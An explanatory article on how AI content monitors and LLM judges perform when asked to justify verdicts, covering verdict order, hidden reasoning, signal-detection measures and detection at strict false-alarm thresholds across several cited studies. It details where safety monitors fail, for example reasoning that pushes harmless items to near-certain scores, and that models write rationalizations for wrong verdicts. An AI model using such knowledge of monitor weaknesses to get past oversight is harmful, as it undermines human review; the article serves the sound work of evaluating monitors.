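# Does asking an AI monitor to justify its verdict change what it catches?

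## What a monitor can be asked to produce, and how its errors are measured

An AI monitor is a language model that inspects what a person or another AI system has produced and flags problems. Companies and researchers use monitors to screen forum posts and chatbot conversations, check factual claims and review code. A monitor's verdict is its final decision to flag or pass an item. Whoever writes the monitor's instructions can ask for only the verdict, or also for reasons, quotations from the text, or an explanation for a human reviewer. Longer answers take more time and cost more money. One argument for paying for them is that a monitor that has to give reasons will be right more often, which can be tested.

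Suppose a tenants' forum uses a monitor to decide whether each post is harmful, and a member writes, "Somebody should pay that landlord a visit tonight." This may be a threat or a call for volunteers to deliver a letter. The monitor receives one prompt containing an instruction, the forum's policy and the post, and has to estimate how likely the post is to break the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines content moderation in this way.

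### Five output formats

| Format | What the monitor writes about the landlord post, in order |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Flag" |
| Verdict-first | "Flag", then a sentence explaining that the post hints at violence |
| Reason-first | A paragraph weighing the threat against the innocent reading, then "Flag" |
| Evidence-first | The words "pay that landlord a visit tonight", copied out, then "Flag" |
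| Bare verdict after hidden reasoning | Reasoning that the operator may never see, then "Flag" |

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) includes templates for verdict-only and verdict-first answers. It accompanies a model that OpenAI trained to classify text under whatever written policy the operator supplies. When speed matters most, the model returns a single character, 0 or 1. When the operator wants a rationale, OpenAI advises having the model give its label first and then explain it in a sentence or two.

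*CARO* (2026) uses an evidence-first prompt, in which a model writes an analysis, extracts the harmful content from a sentence, and then classifies the sentence. "Harmless" is one of the permitted classes, so the prompt tells the model to extract harmful content even from sentences that contain none.

The formats differ a good deal in how long they take. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several monitors of about the same size. Llama Guard 3, which gives only a verdict, took 29 milliseconds per item. GuardReasoner, which reasons first, wrote about 270 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and took 792 milliseconds. ThinkGuard, which gives its verdict first, took 38 milliseconds to do so and another 1,453 milliseconds to write the optional explanation. Comparing the monitors' accuracy scores doesn't isolate the effect of putting the verdict or the reasoning first,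 because different teams trained them in different ways.

### Why the order matters

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, and compute each token from the prompt plus everything they have written so far. Call the prompt x, the reasoning r and the verdict v. For a reason-first monitor, the probability of the whole answer splits into two factors:

P(r, v | x) = P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

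The second factor is the probability of the verdict given both the prompt and the reasoning. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses this formula for a model that judges images with text on them. If the monitor gives its verdict first and writes an explanation e afterwards, the split becomes

P(v, e | x) = P(v | x) × P(e | x, v)

and e has dropped out of the factor for the verdict. Say the monitor flags the landlord post and then, while explaining, writes that the member probably wanted help with a letter. The flag stands.

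In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) wrote two prompts for scoring the truth of a statement from 0 to 100. One asked for the score and then an explanation, and the other asked for a thorough analysis and then the score. They tried both orders because their intuition was that a model that has already given a score will probably write an explanation to match it.

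A prompt that asks for an explanation after the verdict may still change the verdict, because the request is part of x. A monitor whose prompt ends "then explain your decision, citing the rule" has a different x from one whose prompt ends "answer 0 or 1", so P(v | x) may differ between them before either writes anything. An operator can rule this out by sending the request only after the monitor has given its verdict, so that neither the request nor the explanation can affect it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses this design, requesting an explanation and verbatim quotations from the policy in a separate message after the model's decision.

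To separate the effect of being asked to explain from the effect of reasoning first, an experiment needs three matched formats: an answer alone, an answer followed by an explanation, and an explanation followed by an answer. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, ran all three on models playing respondents in a housing survey. When the explanation came first, between 20.6% and 35.3% of the answers, depending on the model, differed from those the same model gave with no explanation. The design is the right one to copy, although these answers were opinions, not verdicts on harmful text, and some of the disagreement may be ordinary sampling variation because each run was an independent generation.

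Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested whether the order of verdict and justification affects accuracy by having models check 500 factual claims against supplied evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, was right 69.7% of the time when it gave the verdict first and 72.5% when it wrote the justification first. The difference is 14 claims on a single run, which is in the expected direction but too small to rely on.

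Devasier mainly studied LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in all the positions of its answer over many passes instead of writing left to right. The order of the text is therefore not the order of computation, and LLaDA settled its verdict within the first few steps whichever order the prompt asked for. Devasier also fixed a justification in place and had the model fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 97.1% with justifications written by human annotators, and 57.3% with justifications that LLaDA had earlier written around a wrong verdict. Existing text can make a verdict more or less accurate, and a monitor that writes its reasons first is exposed to both effects.

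### Reasoning the operator did not ask for

So far "verdict only" has meant that the monitor writes nothing before the verdict, but this doesn't hold for many current models. Reasoning models generate working text before the visible answer, and they may do so whether or not the prompt asks for reasons. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard writes this text in a separate channel, at low, medium or high effort, even when the visible output is a single 0 or 1.

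Operators often cannot switch off a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on, the model determines when and how much to think, and a request to disable it returns an error. Anthropic also found that a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra likewise rejects requests that set its reasoning effort to "none", and OpenAI's interface does not show the raw reasoning. An experimenter who sends these models a verdict-only prompt may get a reasoned verdict on one post and an unreasoned one on the next.

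This makes formats harder to compare. Devasier also tested Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, and the small advantage of justifying first disappeared, with scores of 89.5% when the verdict came first and 88.0% when the justification did. This would be expected if the model had already done the useful reasoning in both conditions, though 500 claims are not enough to establish that.

OpenAI's guide tells operators that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully when they require a rationale, and that the deeper reasoning often catches nuances that simpler formats miss. The guide includes no measurements of this effect. The recommended rationale comes after the label, so writing it cannot improve the label. If the claim is right, requesting a rationale must change the hidden reasoning that the model writes before the label. More hidden reasoning does not always help, however. Vaugrante and Hagendorff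 (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared low and medium reasoning effort in ten reasoning models that graded answers as correct or incorrect, and found no effect on accuracy or leniency. Their judges were given the correct answer, so they had less to work out.

### Counting errors

A monitor can miss harmful posts or flag harmless ones, so its errors are measured with two rates. The detection rate is the share of harmful posts that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. Many monitors produce a score, such as a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a post counts as flagged. If the landlord post scores 0.6, it is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Raising the threshold generally lowers both rates and never increases either, while lowering it has the opposite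 effect.

A higher detection rate means very little on its own, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect one. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is not much more informative. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that had to judge whether a situation called for using a tool. The models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one hardly ever used the tool, even where it should have, while the other used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

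Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two things that these figures mix together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a judge tells problems from harmless cases. The criterion, written c, is how readily it flags:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

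The formulas model the evidence of harm as two bell curves on a line, one for harmless posts and one, further to the right, for harmful posts. The judge flags every post to the right of a cutoff. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, and the criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means the judge is lenient, and a negative c means it is strict.

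Now let the forum's monitor loose on 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts. With a verdict-only prompt it flags 69 of the harmful posts and 16 of the harmless ones. The forum then adds a demand for reasons, and the monitor flags 84 of the harmful posts. That looks like progress, until one notices that it now also flags 31 of the harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | d′ | c |
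|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 69 | 16 | 1.49 | 0.25 |
| With a demand for reasons | 84 | 31 | 1.49 | −0.25 |
| A monitor that really discriminates better | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |

For the verdict-only prompt, z(69%) is 0.50 and z(16%) is −0.99, which gives a d′ of 1.49 and a c of 0.25. When the prompt also asks for reasons, d′ is still 1.49 but c is −0.25. The monitor catches 15 more harmful posts because it flags posts more readily, whether or not they are harmful. The forum could have had the same result without asking for reasons, by lowering the threshold for flagging.

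On a real forum, the stricter monitor would also raise more false alarms for each true one than it does in the table, because harmful posts are rare. If one post in a thousand is harmful, it would raise 84 true alarms and about 31,000 false ones among 100,000 posts. Operators therefore care most about how much a monitor catches when its false alarm rate is very low.

The function z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so a monitor that catches all 100 harmful posts has no finite d′. Researchers correct for this, typically by adding half a flag to the count and one post to the total. A more serious problem is that the formulas assume the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal widths in 168,000 factual trials with three language models.

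If the widths were equal, lowering the threshold would raise z(detection rate) by one unit for every unit it raised z(false alarm rate). In Cacioli's data, z(detection rate) rose by as little as 0.52. If the figure for the forum's monitor were 0.5, lowering the threshold until the monitor flagged 31 harmless posts would raise the number of harmful posts it flagged to only 77, and d′ would fall from 1.49 to 1.24 even though the monitor's scores had not changed. A modest difference in d′ between two prompts with very different false alarm rates is therefore weak evidence. Comparing detection rates at the same false alarm rate is safer, as is comparing the whole curve that the two rates trace as the threshold moves.

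### What a demand for justification could change

Asking a monitor to justify its verdict might change its sensitivity. While writing out its reasons, the monitor might notice a detail in the policy or the post that separates threats from errands, and so catch more threats without flagging more errands. Writing out reasons might also lead it to abandon a correct verdict.

The demand might instead move the criterion, as changes of wording often do. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, and counted refusing an unsafe request as a detection. Average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it moved in the same direction in all 13 models. Average d′ ranged from 2.25 to 2.46, with no consistent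 direction across models. The result is good evidence that prompts move the criterion but weaker evidence that they do not change sensitivity, because the two gaps are similar in size and c, being half a sum, has half the sampling error of d′.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw something similar in their graders. Longer and more detailed prompts, which included a step-by-step reasoning procedure, hardly changed accuracy, but the share of errors in which the grader accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they study people who expect to justify their judgments, because these people may become more discerning or merely more severe.

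The remaining possibility is that a justification leaves the verdicts unchanged but improves the record. A moderator who sees "pay that landlord a visit tonight" next to the rule on threats can check the flag in seconds, and can reverse it after reading the rest of the thread. The monitor's own d′ and c don't measure this benefit. Any effect would appear in the mistakes that remain after the moderator's check, and an explanation can also add to those mistakes by supporting a wrong verdict. When Devasier forced wrong verdicts on LLaDA, the model wrote a justification supporting the wrong verdict in 56% of cases.

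## What reasoning before the verdict does to a monitor's scores

Reasoning before the verdict changes a monitor's scores as well as its verdicts. In most of the experiments so far, it has made the highest scores less useful for separating harmful messages from harmless ones. This matters when an operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms. The monitor will miss few additional harmful messages if it scores them above harmless ones, but many if it gives both kinds high scores.

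The score usually comes from the verdict token. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, so the operator can read the probabilities of "Unsafe" and "Safe" at the place where the verdict belongs:

score = P("Unsafe") / [P("Unsafe") + P("Safe")]

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this formula for a judge that answers yes or no, and treats the printed answer as a one-bit version of the score that discards most of the ranking information. Suppose a monitor gives the landlord post 0.6 and an explicit death threat 0.97. It prints "Unsafe" for both, so an operator with time to review only one needs the scores to choose between them.

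### The same models with reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on deciding whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response was safe, and on hallucination detection, which meant deciding whether a supplied text supported an answer. It covered five ordinary models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, three reasoning models, and three monitors with extra training (fine-tuning) for one of the tasks.

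The researchers tested each model with and without reasoning. To turn off reasoning in a reasoning model, they put an empty thinking section at the start of its answer. To score a model with reasoning on, they let it finish one chain of reasoning, appended the opening of the verdict field, and read the probabilities of the two labels at that point.

Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 pairings of a model with a job. But when the researchers raised the threshold until each model flagged at most 1% of the harmless items, reasoning lowered all 19 averages, by 0.9 to 26.2 percentage points.

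The gap was widest for a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on the training data of GuardReasoner, a monitor that reasons before its verdict. The model was more accurate on safety with reasoning (80.6%) than without (76.9%), but at a 1% false alarm rate it detected 13.8% of the harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without.

To see what this means for an operator, take 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and apply the model's average rates:

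| Setting | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default threshold of 0.5 | 77 | 1,515 | 5% |
| With reasoning, 1% false alarm rate | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| Without reasoning, 1% false alarm rate | 40 | 99 | 29% |

At the default threshold, the reasoning monitor seems to detect harm well, but moderators would have to read 1,592 flagged messages to find 77 harmful ones. If they can handle only about a hundred false alarms, they catch nearly three times as many harmful messages with the monitor that doesn't reason. Results on a real forum would not match these figures exactly, because they are averages over nine test sets and the researchers set a separate threshold for each.

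### Accuracy can rise while the ranking gets worse

A monitor can be more accurate and yet much worse at a strict threshold, partly because accuracy depends on where the default threshold happens to fall. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For the fine-tuned safety model, Chegini and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.855 with reasoning and 0.884 without, so the model ranked the messages slightly worse with reasoning, even though it was more accurate.

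The untuned Llama 3 8B shows how this happens. Chegini and colleagues traced how each of its verdicts changed when they switched reasoning on. The rates below, along with d′ and c, are calculated from their counts. A higher c means a more lenient monitor.

| Job | Reasoning | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Off | 69.5% | 12.9% | 80.1% | 1.64 | 0.31 |
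| Safety | On | 52.3% | 5.3% | 77.9% | 1.67 | 0.78 |
| Hallucination | Off | 34.9% | 2.8% | 67.2% | 1.52 | 1.15 |
| Hallucination | On | 59.9% | 14.7% | 73.1% | 1.30 | 0.40 |

Reasoning made this model more lenient about safety and stricter about hallucinations. Its accuracy on hallucinations rose by six points, but its d′ fell and its AUROC dropped from 0.794 to 0.757. Without reasoning, the model had passed nearly two thirds of the unsupported answers, so almost any change that made it flag more answers, such as a lower threshold, would have raised its accuracy.

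The gain was different for QwQ-32B, one of the reasoning models, because reasoning improved its sensitivity over most of the range. Its AUROC for hallucinations was 0.921 with reasoning and 0.889 without. At a 15% false alarm rate, it detected 84.8% of hallucinations with reasoning and 77.4% without. The two modes were level at a 3% rate, and at 1% it detected fewer with reasoning, 39.2% against 51.8%. An operator who can tolerate one false alarm in twenty harmless items should probably use reasoning.

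### How a harmless message reaches 0.99

One harmless prompt in the experiment was a request for the script of a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. Chegini and colleagues cut off the untuned Llama 3 8B's reasoning after each token and read the score the model would have given at that point.

Before the model began reasoning, the score was 0.09. It fell almost to zero while the model described the request as creative and potentially educational. Then the model wrote "However", and within a couple of tokens the score was 0.65, although the model had not yet named a problem. The score fluctuated for a sentence. When the model wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, the score rose to 0.99 and stayed there.

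When a monitor's reasoning ends with a warning about scams, "Unsafe" is the obvious next word, whatever the message was like. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same problem in a judge that fills in a reasoning field before its verdict field. The judge decides in the reasoning, and the verdict token repeats that decision. In the notation of the previous section, the score is P(v | x, r), which measures how clearly the reasoning r points to a verdict, while the operator wanted to know how likely the message x was to be harmful.

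Chegini and colleagues found the same climb when they averaged many such paths, and concluded that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors. But they averaged only over false alarms, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) offers a useful way to see why. It splits each step's change in the probability that a model's current answer is correct into an expected part, the drift, and a surprise that averages zero. The same split works for a monitor's score s after step t:

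s(t+1) − s(t) = drift + surprise

Suppose a monitor gives 100 harmless messages a starting score of 0.10 each, and reasoning then moves ten of them to 1 and ninety to 0. The average score is still 0.10, so it has not drifted. But a plot of only the ten false alarms will show scores rising from 0.10 to 1, because selecting the false alarms selects the messages whose scores went up.

The counts for the untuned model suggest that reasoning usually moved the scores of harmless messages in the right direction. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 of 8,474 harmless messages. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. These are a problem because reasoning tends to leave such errors with scores near 1, where the true detections are.

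The highest-scoring harmless messages determine where a strict threshold falls. With 9,900 harmless messages and a 1% limit on false positives, the threshold must be higher than the scores of all but 99 of them. If reasoning has pushed 300 harmless messages above 0.99, the threshold must also be above 0.99, and the monitor misses every harmful message that scores 0.98.

Reasoning harms detection only when it changes the order of the scores near the top or creates ties there that no threshold can split. If it pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept the order, the operator could move the threshold and catch exactly the same messages.

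A rough comparison suggests that the fine-tuned model's scores did little to separate harmful from harmless items among those it flagged. At the default threshold, the model detected 76.9% of harmful items with a false alarm rate of 15.3%. Keeping one in fifteen of those flags at random would have cut the false alarm rate to about 1% and the detection rate to about 5%. Using the model's scores to choose which flags to keep raised the detection rate to 13.8%.

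On HarmBench, a test set of chatbot responses, the model detected 0.4% of the harmful responses at a 5% false alarm rate. Selecting at random from the responses it flagged by default would have caught about 10%. Either harmless responses scored higher than the harmful ones, or so many responses tied for the top score that the threshold had to exclude them all.

### Where the loss shrinks or reverses

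Fine-tuning produced most of the gap between 13.8% and 40.0%, which is the extreme case. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama 3 8B detected 29.5% of harmful items with reasoning and 31.8% without. Training on GuardReasoner's data lowered the score with reasoning to 13.8% and raised the score without it to 40.0%. Untuned reasoning models also showed wide gaps on safety. QwQ-32B, for example, detected 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without.

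On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 in the hallucination tests, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's detection rate at 1% false alarms from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low false alarm rate at the default threshold, 2.4%. The threshold needed to rise only a little to bring false alarms down to 1%, so the order of the highest scores mattered less. A low default rate doesn't guarantee a gain, though. On HaluEval, another hallucination set, the default rate was 5.9%, and reasoning lowered detection from 66.2% to 45.9%.

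Chegini and colleagues recovered part of the loss by telling the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages to chatbots, this raised QwQ-32B's detection rate with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, and that of K2-Think, another reasoning model, from 35.9% to 55.0%. The false alarm rate stayed at 1%, so a looser threshold cannot explain the rise, and the instruction must have improved how well the scores ranked unsafe messages above safe ones. The models still generally did better without reasoning.

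In the version of the paper published in March 2026, Chegini and colleagues tested whether reasoning lowered detection because it was one-sided, as it became in the YouTube example. They had the untuned Llama 3 8B list reasons for both verdicts before choosing. On one safety set, its detection rate was 44.0% without reasoning, 15.9% with ordinary reasoning, and about 21% with reasons for both verdicts, whichever side it argued first.

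### Confidence stated in words

Many operators cannot read token probabilities because the company that runs the model does not release them. They can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. With these stated scores, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's average detection rate on safety at 1% false alarms from 10.0% to 15.5%. With token scores under the same prompt, reasoning lowered the rate from 30.6% to 16.8%.

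The best result from stated confidence was about half the best result from token scores. Using stated confidence, the monitor caught nothing on five of the nine safety sets without reasoning, and nothing on four with reasoning. Yet the two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8.

The likely cause is that stated scores are coarse. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 95 to half of the harmful messages and 3% of the harmless ones. A threshold of 95 produces too many false alarms, and any higher threshold misses all of those harmful messages. Token probabilities can separate 0.951 from 0.957, but a model asked for a number tends to reuse the same few.

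The effect of reasoning also varied by dataset. Detection rose from 5.2% to 29.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and from 0% to 42.3% on XSTest, a set of chatbot responses, but fell from 4.7% to 0% on AegisSafety. Reasoning may have led the model to use a wider range of scores on some sets, though Chegini and colleagues did not establish this. Reasoning is the better choice on average for an operator who has only the model's stated confidence to go on, but the operator needs to check the threshold on their own messages.

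### The same sharpening in judges that give grades

Reasoning also narrows the spread of scores when models do other kinds of judging. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had models grade chatbot answers from 1 to 9, or compare two answers, and checked the results against human preferences. When a model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each of the nine numbers. The usual practice is to use only the most likely number, the mode. Wang and colleagues also computed the mean, weighting each grade by its probability.

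The mode and the mean can differ when two answers are close. Suppose the likeliest grade for both is 7, but the judge gives 8 a probability of 30% for the first answer and 5% for the second. The answers tie by the mode, but the first has a higher mean if the two distributions are otherwise alike. When GPT-4o graded without reasoning on RewardBench, a test of agreement with human preferences, 17% of pairs tied by the mode. The mean had an accuracy of 72% on those pairs, so the probabilities contained plenty of information that the printed grades did not.

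The judges' grades retained less of this information when they reasoned first. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench was about 0.8 of a grade without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Wang and colleagues measured the spread for two models, three kinds of judgment and two test sets, and it was narrower with reasoning in all twelve comparisons.

Whether reasoning helped could therefore depend on whether they used the mode, which is the grade the model prints, or the mean. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, removing the reasoning lowered the mode's accuracy from 85.1% to 84.0%, which on its own suggests that reasoning helps a little, but raised the mean's accuracy from 87.4% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing it raised the mode's accuracy from 69.6% to 72.2% and the mean's from 72.7% to 79.3%.

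Wang and colleagues had the judges grade quality, and they used only one prompt for each kind of judgment. Reasoning helped small judges a good deal when they chose the better of two answers. Still, the results make it harder to attribute the losses in *Reasoning's Razor* to a quirk of safety tests.

### Does the loss come from reading only one chain?

There is a serious objection to all these comparisons. Without reasoning, the score is P(flag | x), the model's probability of flagging the message. With reasoning, it is P(flag | x, r), which depends on the particular chain r that the model happened to write. The proper counterpart of the first score is the average over all the chains it might have written:

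P(flag | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(flag | x, r), summed over every possible chain r

If the monitor reads the landlord post as a threat in six out of ten reasoning chains, its average score is about 0.6, but any single chain will give something like 0.99 or 0.01. The monitor would then lose its intermediate scores because the experimenter sampled only one chain.

Scoring each message from a single chain of reasoning could also give too many harmless messages very high scores. If each of 9,900 harmless messages has a 2% chance of producing an alarming chain that leads to a score of 0.99, about 198 of them will get that score, twice as many as a 1% false alarm rate allows. If the monitor averaged the scores from many chains, each message would score about 0.03, far below a strict threshold.

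How much this matters depends on how often a second reasoning chain leads to a different verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) ran a reason-first monitor for text and images five times on the same inputs. Two chains for the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images. In an earlier study of text monitors, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) found that a majority vote over several chains changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs.

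At a rate of 2.5%, two runs would disagree on about 250 of the 10,000 messages above. In about half of these, 125, the first run would flag the message and the second would pass it. Even if all 125 were false alarms, the second run would repeat about 1,390 of the first run's 1,515 false alarms. Most of the false alarms would therefore not come from random variation between runs, and averaging scores across runs would leave them near the top.

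This estimate combines one monitor's disagreement rate with another's false alarm rate, though both were trained on data that GuardReasoner's developers released. Under this estimate, averaging verdicts across runs could still help somewhat. It could separate a false alarm that recurs in 92% of runs from a true detection that recurs in 99%, but an operator would need dozens of runs per message. Nobody has measured how often QwQ-32B's verdicts change between runs on these tests, where the gap was also wide.

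The direct experiment would be to average the score over, say, twenty chains and measure detection at a 1% false alarm rate. Chegini and colleagues did not run it, and Wang and colleagues list the aggregation of many reasoning runs among the things they left out. Related results are mixed:

- *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) estimated judges' confidence from the agreement between repeated runs. For most models the estimates matched actual accuracy best at 10 runs, and with more runs the models tended to become overconfident.
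- *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for others. The reasoning models started at about 95% or better, so they had much less room to improve.
- *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) points the other way. On tasks with several correct solutions, longer reasoning went with lower confidence, and voting over samples made confidence more accurate.

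Reading a single chain probably accounts for part of the loss, and for monitors like Na's probably the smaller part.

### Averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues used an average that takes much less compute. They ran each model once with reasoning and once without, and weighted the two scores equally. On the hallucination tests, this raised QwQ-32B's detection rate at 1% false alarms to 58.0%, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it. Accuracy was 86.0%, about the same as with reasoning alone. The combined score detected 79.2% on CovidQA and 69.0% on HaluEval, in both cases more than either mode alone.

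Averaging the two scores separates messages that tie with reasoning. If two messages both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.9 and 0.2 without it, their averages are about 0.95 and 0.60. A message that scores 0.01 with reasoning cannot average more than about 0.5, however high it scores without reasoning. The score with reasoning therefore determines which messages are candidates for a flag, and the score without it ranks them.

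The run without reasoning adds little compute, since it doesn't have to write anything. Averaging the scores protects an operator from the worst effects of reasoning, but on safety it was hardly better than leaving reasoning off. For the five ordinary models, the combined score's detection rate at 1% false alarms ranged from 3.1 points below that of the score without reasoning to 1.3 points above it.

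### Evidence from 2026

No published study has repeated the comparison of monitors with and without reasoning at a 1% false alarm rate using the large models of 2026. Na's work comes closest, but its reasoning monitors had one to three billion parameters.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na compared a GuardReasoner monitor with a smaller, 395-million-parameter classifier that outputs only a label. At a 1% false alarm rate, the reasoning monitor detected 10.1% of harmful items and the classifier detected 44.8%. These figures are close to Chegini and colleagues', but the two systems have different architectures, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In a controlled comparison, Na also trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 respectively on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share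 of flags that are correct. These scores rule out much of an advantage for reasoning at the default threshold, but they don't measure performance at strict thresholds.

Na found that 99.8% of the verdict scores from the monitor of text and images were practically 0 or 1. At a 1% false alarm rate, that monitor kept only about a tenth of its detections. Na's own monitor, which does not reason, gave graded scores. When it set aside the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator could send those uncertain cases to human moderators or to a slower monitor that reasons. Scores that are nearly all 0 or 1 can't be used to pick out doubtful cases in this way.

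The leading commercial models are harder to test. Users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they have no score without reasoning to compare or average with the score after reasoning. They could get the score without reasoning from a second, smaller monitor, but nobody has yet tested such a pairing at a strict threshold.

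## Which tasks gain and which lose when a judge reasons first

Many operators never set a strict threshold. They use the verdict the monitor prints and want to know whether reasoning makes it right more often. That depends partly on the task. Reasoning tends to help when a judge has to work something out, and to add little when it can match an answer to a key or recognise a problem on sight. There are exceptions, and in the largest experiment a judge's accuracy without reasoning predicted whether reasoning would help at least as well as the kind of task did.

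### Checking answers against a key

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small language models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) as judges of whether a "student" model had answered a question correctly. The questions came from eight benchmarks: three in mathematics, two in school science and three in what they call general reasoning. The general reasoning benchmarks were HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), WinoGrande (deciding what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Two students, one strong and one weak, each answered about 32,000 questions, so every judge gave nearly 65,000 verdicts in each format.

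In the quick format, the judge had ten tokens, enough to write "Correct" or "Incorrect". In the reasoned format, it could write up to 8,192 tokens, with the verdict at the end. Three models always reason and could not finish in ten tokens, which left 13 to compare. Eight of the 13 were more accurate on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight were more accurate on general questions with reasoned verdicts, but only four showed both patterns.

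The table gives the average accuracy of seven judges, calculated from the results for each benchmark with equal weights.

| Judge | Mathematics, quick | Mathematics, reasoned | General, quick | General, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 67.0% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 89.3% | 91.9% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
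| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.4% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

The judges had an easier job than most monitors. Both prompts included the correct answer, a full worked solution for mathematics problems, and an instruction to look only at the student's final answer. The judges mostly had to find that answer and check whether it matched the correct one.

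The five Qwen3 models also ran with different settings in the two formats. When reasoning first, they used their built-in thinking mode and sampled tokens with some randomness, whereas for quick verdicts they always chose the most likely token. The other eight judges used the same settings in both formats, so their results are easier to interpret. Five of those eight did better on mathematics with quick verdicts. On general questions, four did better with quick verdicts and four did better when they reasoned first.

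### Weak judges gained and strong judges lost

Laddha and colleagues' figures suggest that a model's capability strongly affects whether reasoning helps, although they conclude that the structure of the task decides this, not capability. In mathematics, reasoning helped every judge whose accuracy without it was below 90% and hurt every judge above 90%. Each average covers more than 33,000 verdicts, so this is not sampling error. The five judges that gained all had three billion parameters or fewer.

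The pattern is similar but looser on the general questions. The six judges with quick accuracy below 75% gained between 6.6 and 21.8 percentage points. Results for the five judges above 83% ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 7.9.

Among the better judges, Qwen3 4B made the largest gain on a single benchmark. Its accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 71.43% to 94.55% when it reasoned first. The prompt gave the judge the letter of the correct option, so it didn't need to work out what a pronoun referred to. This counts against Laddha and colleagues' explanation that working out the pronoun takes several steps, which a ten-token verdict leaves no room for. Two other Qwen3 judges also did well without the extra room. In ten tokens, the smaller Qwen3 1.7B scored 85.87% and the larger Qwen3 8B scored 93.84%.

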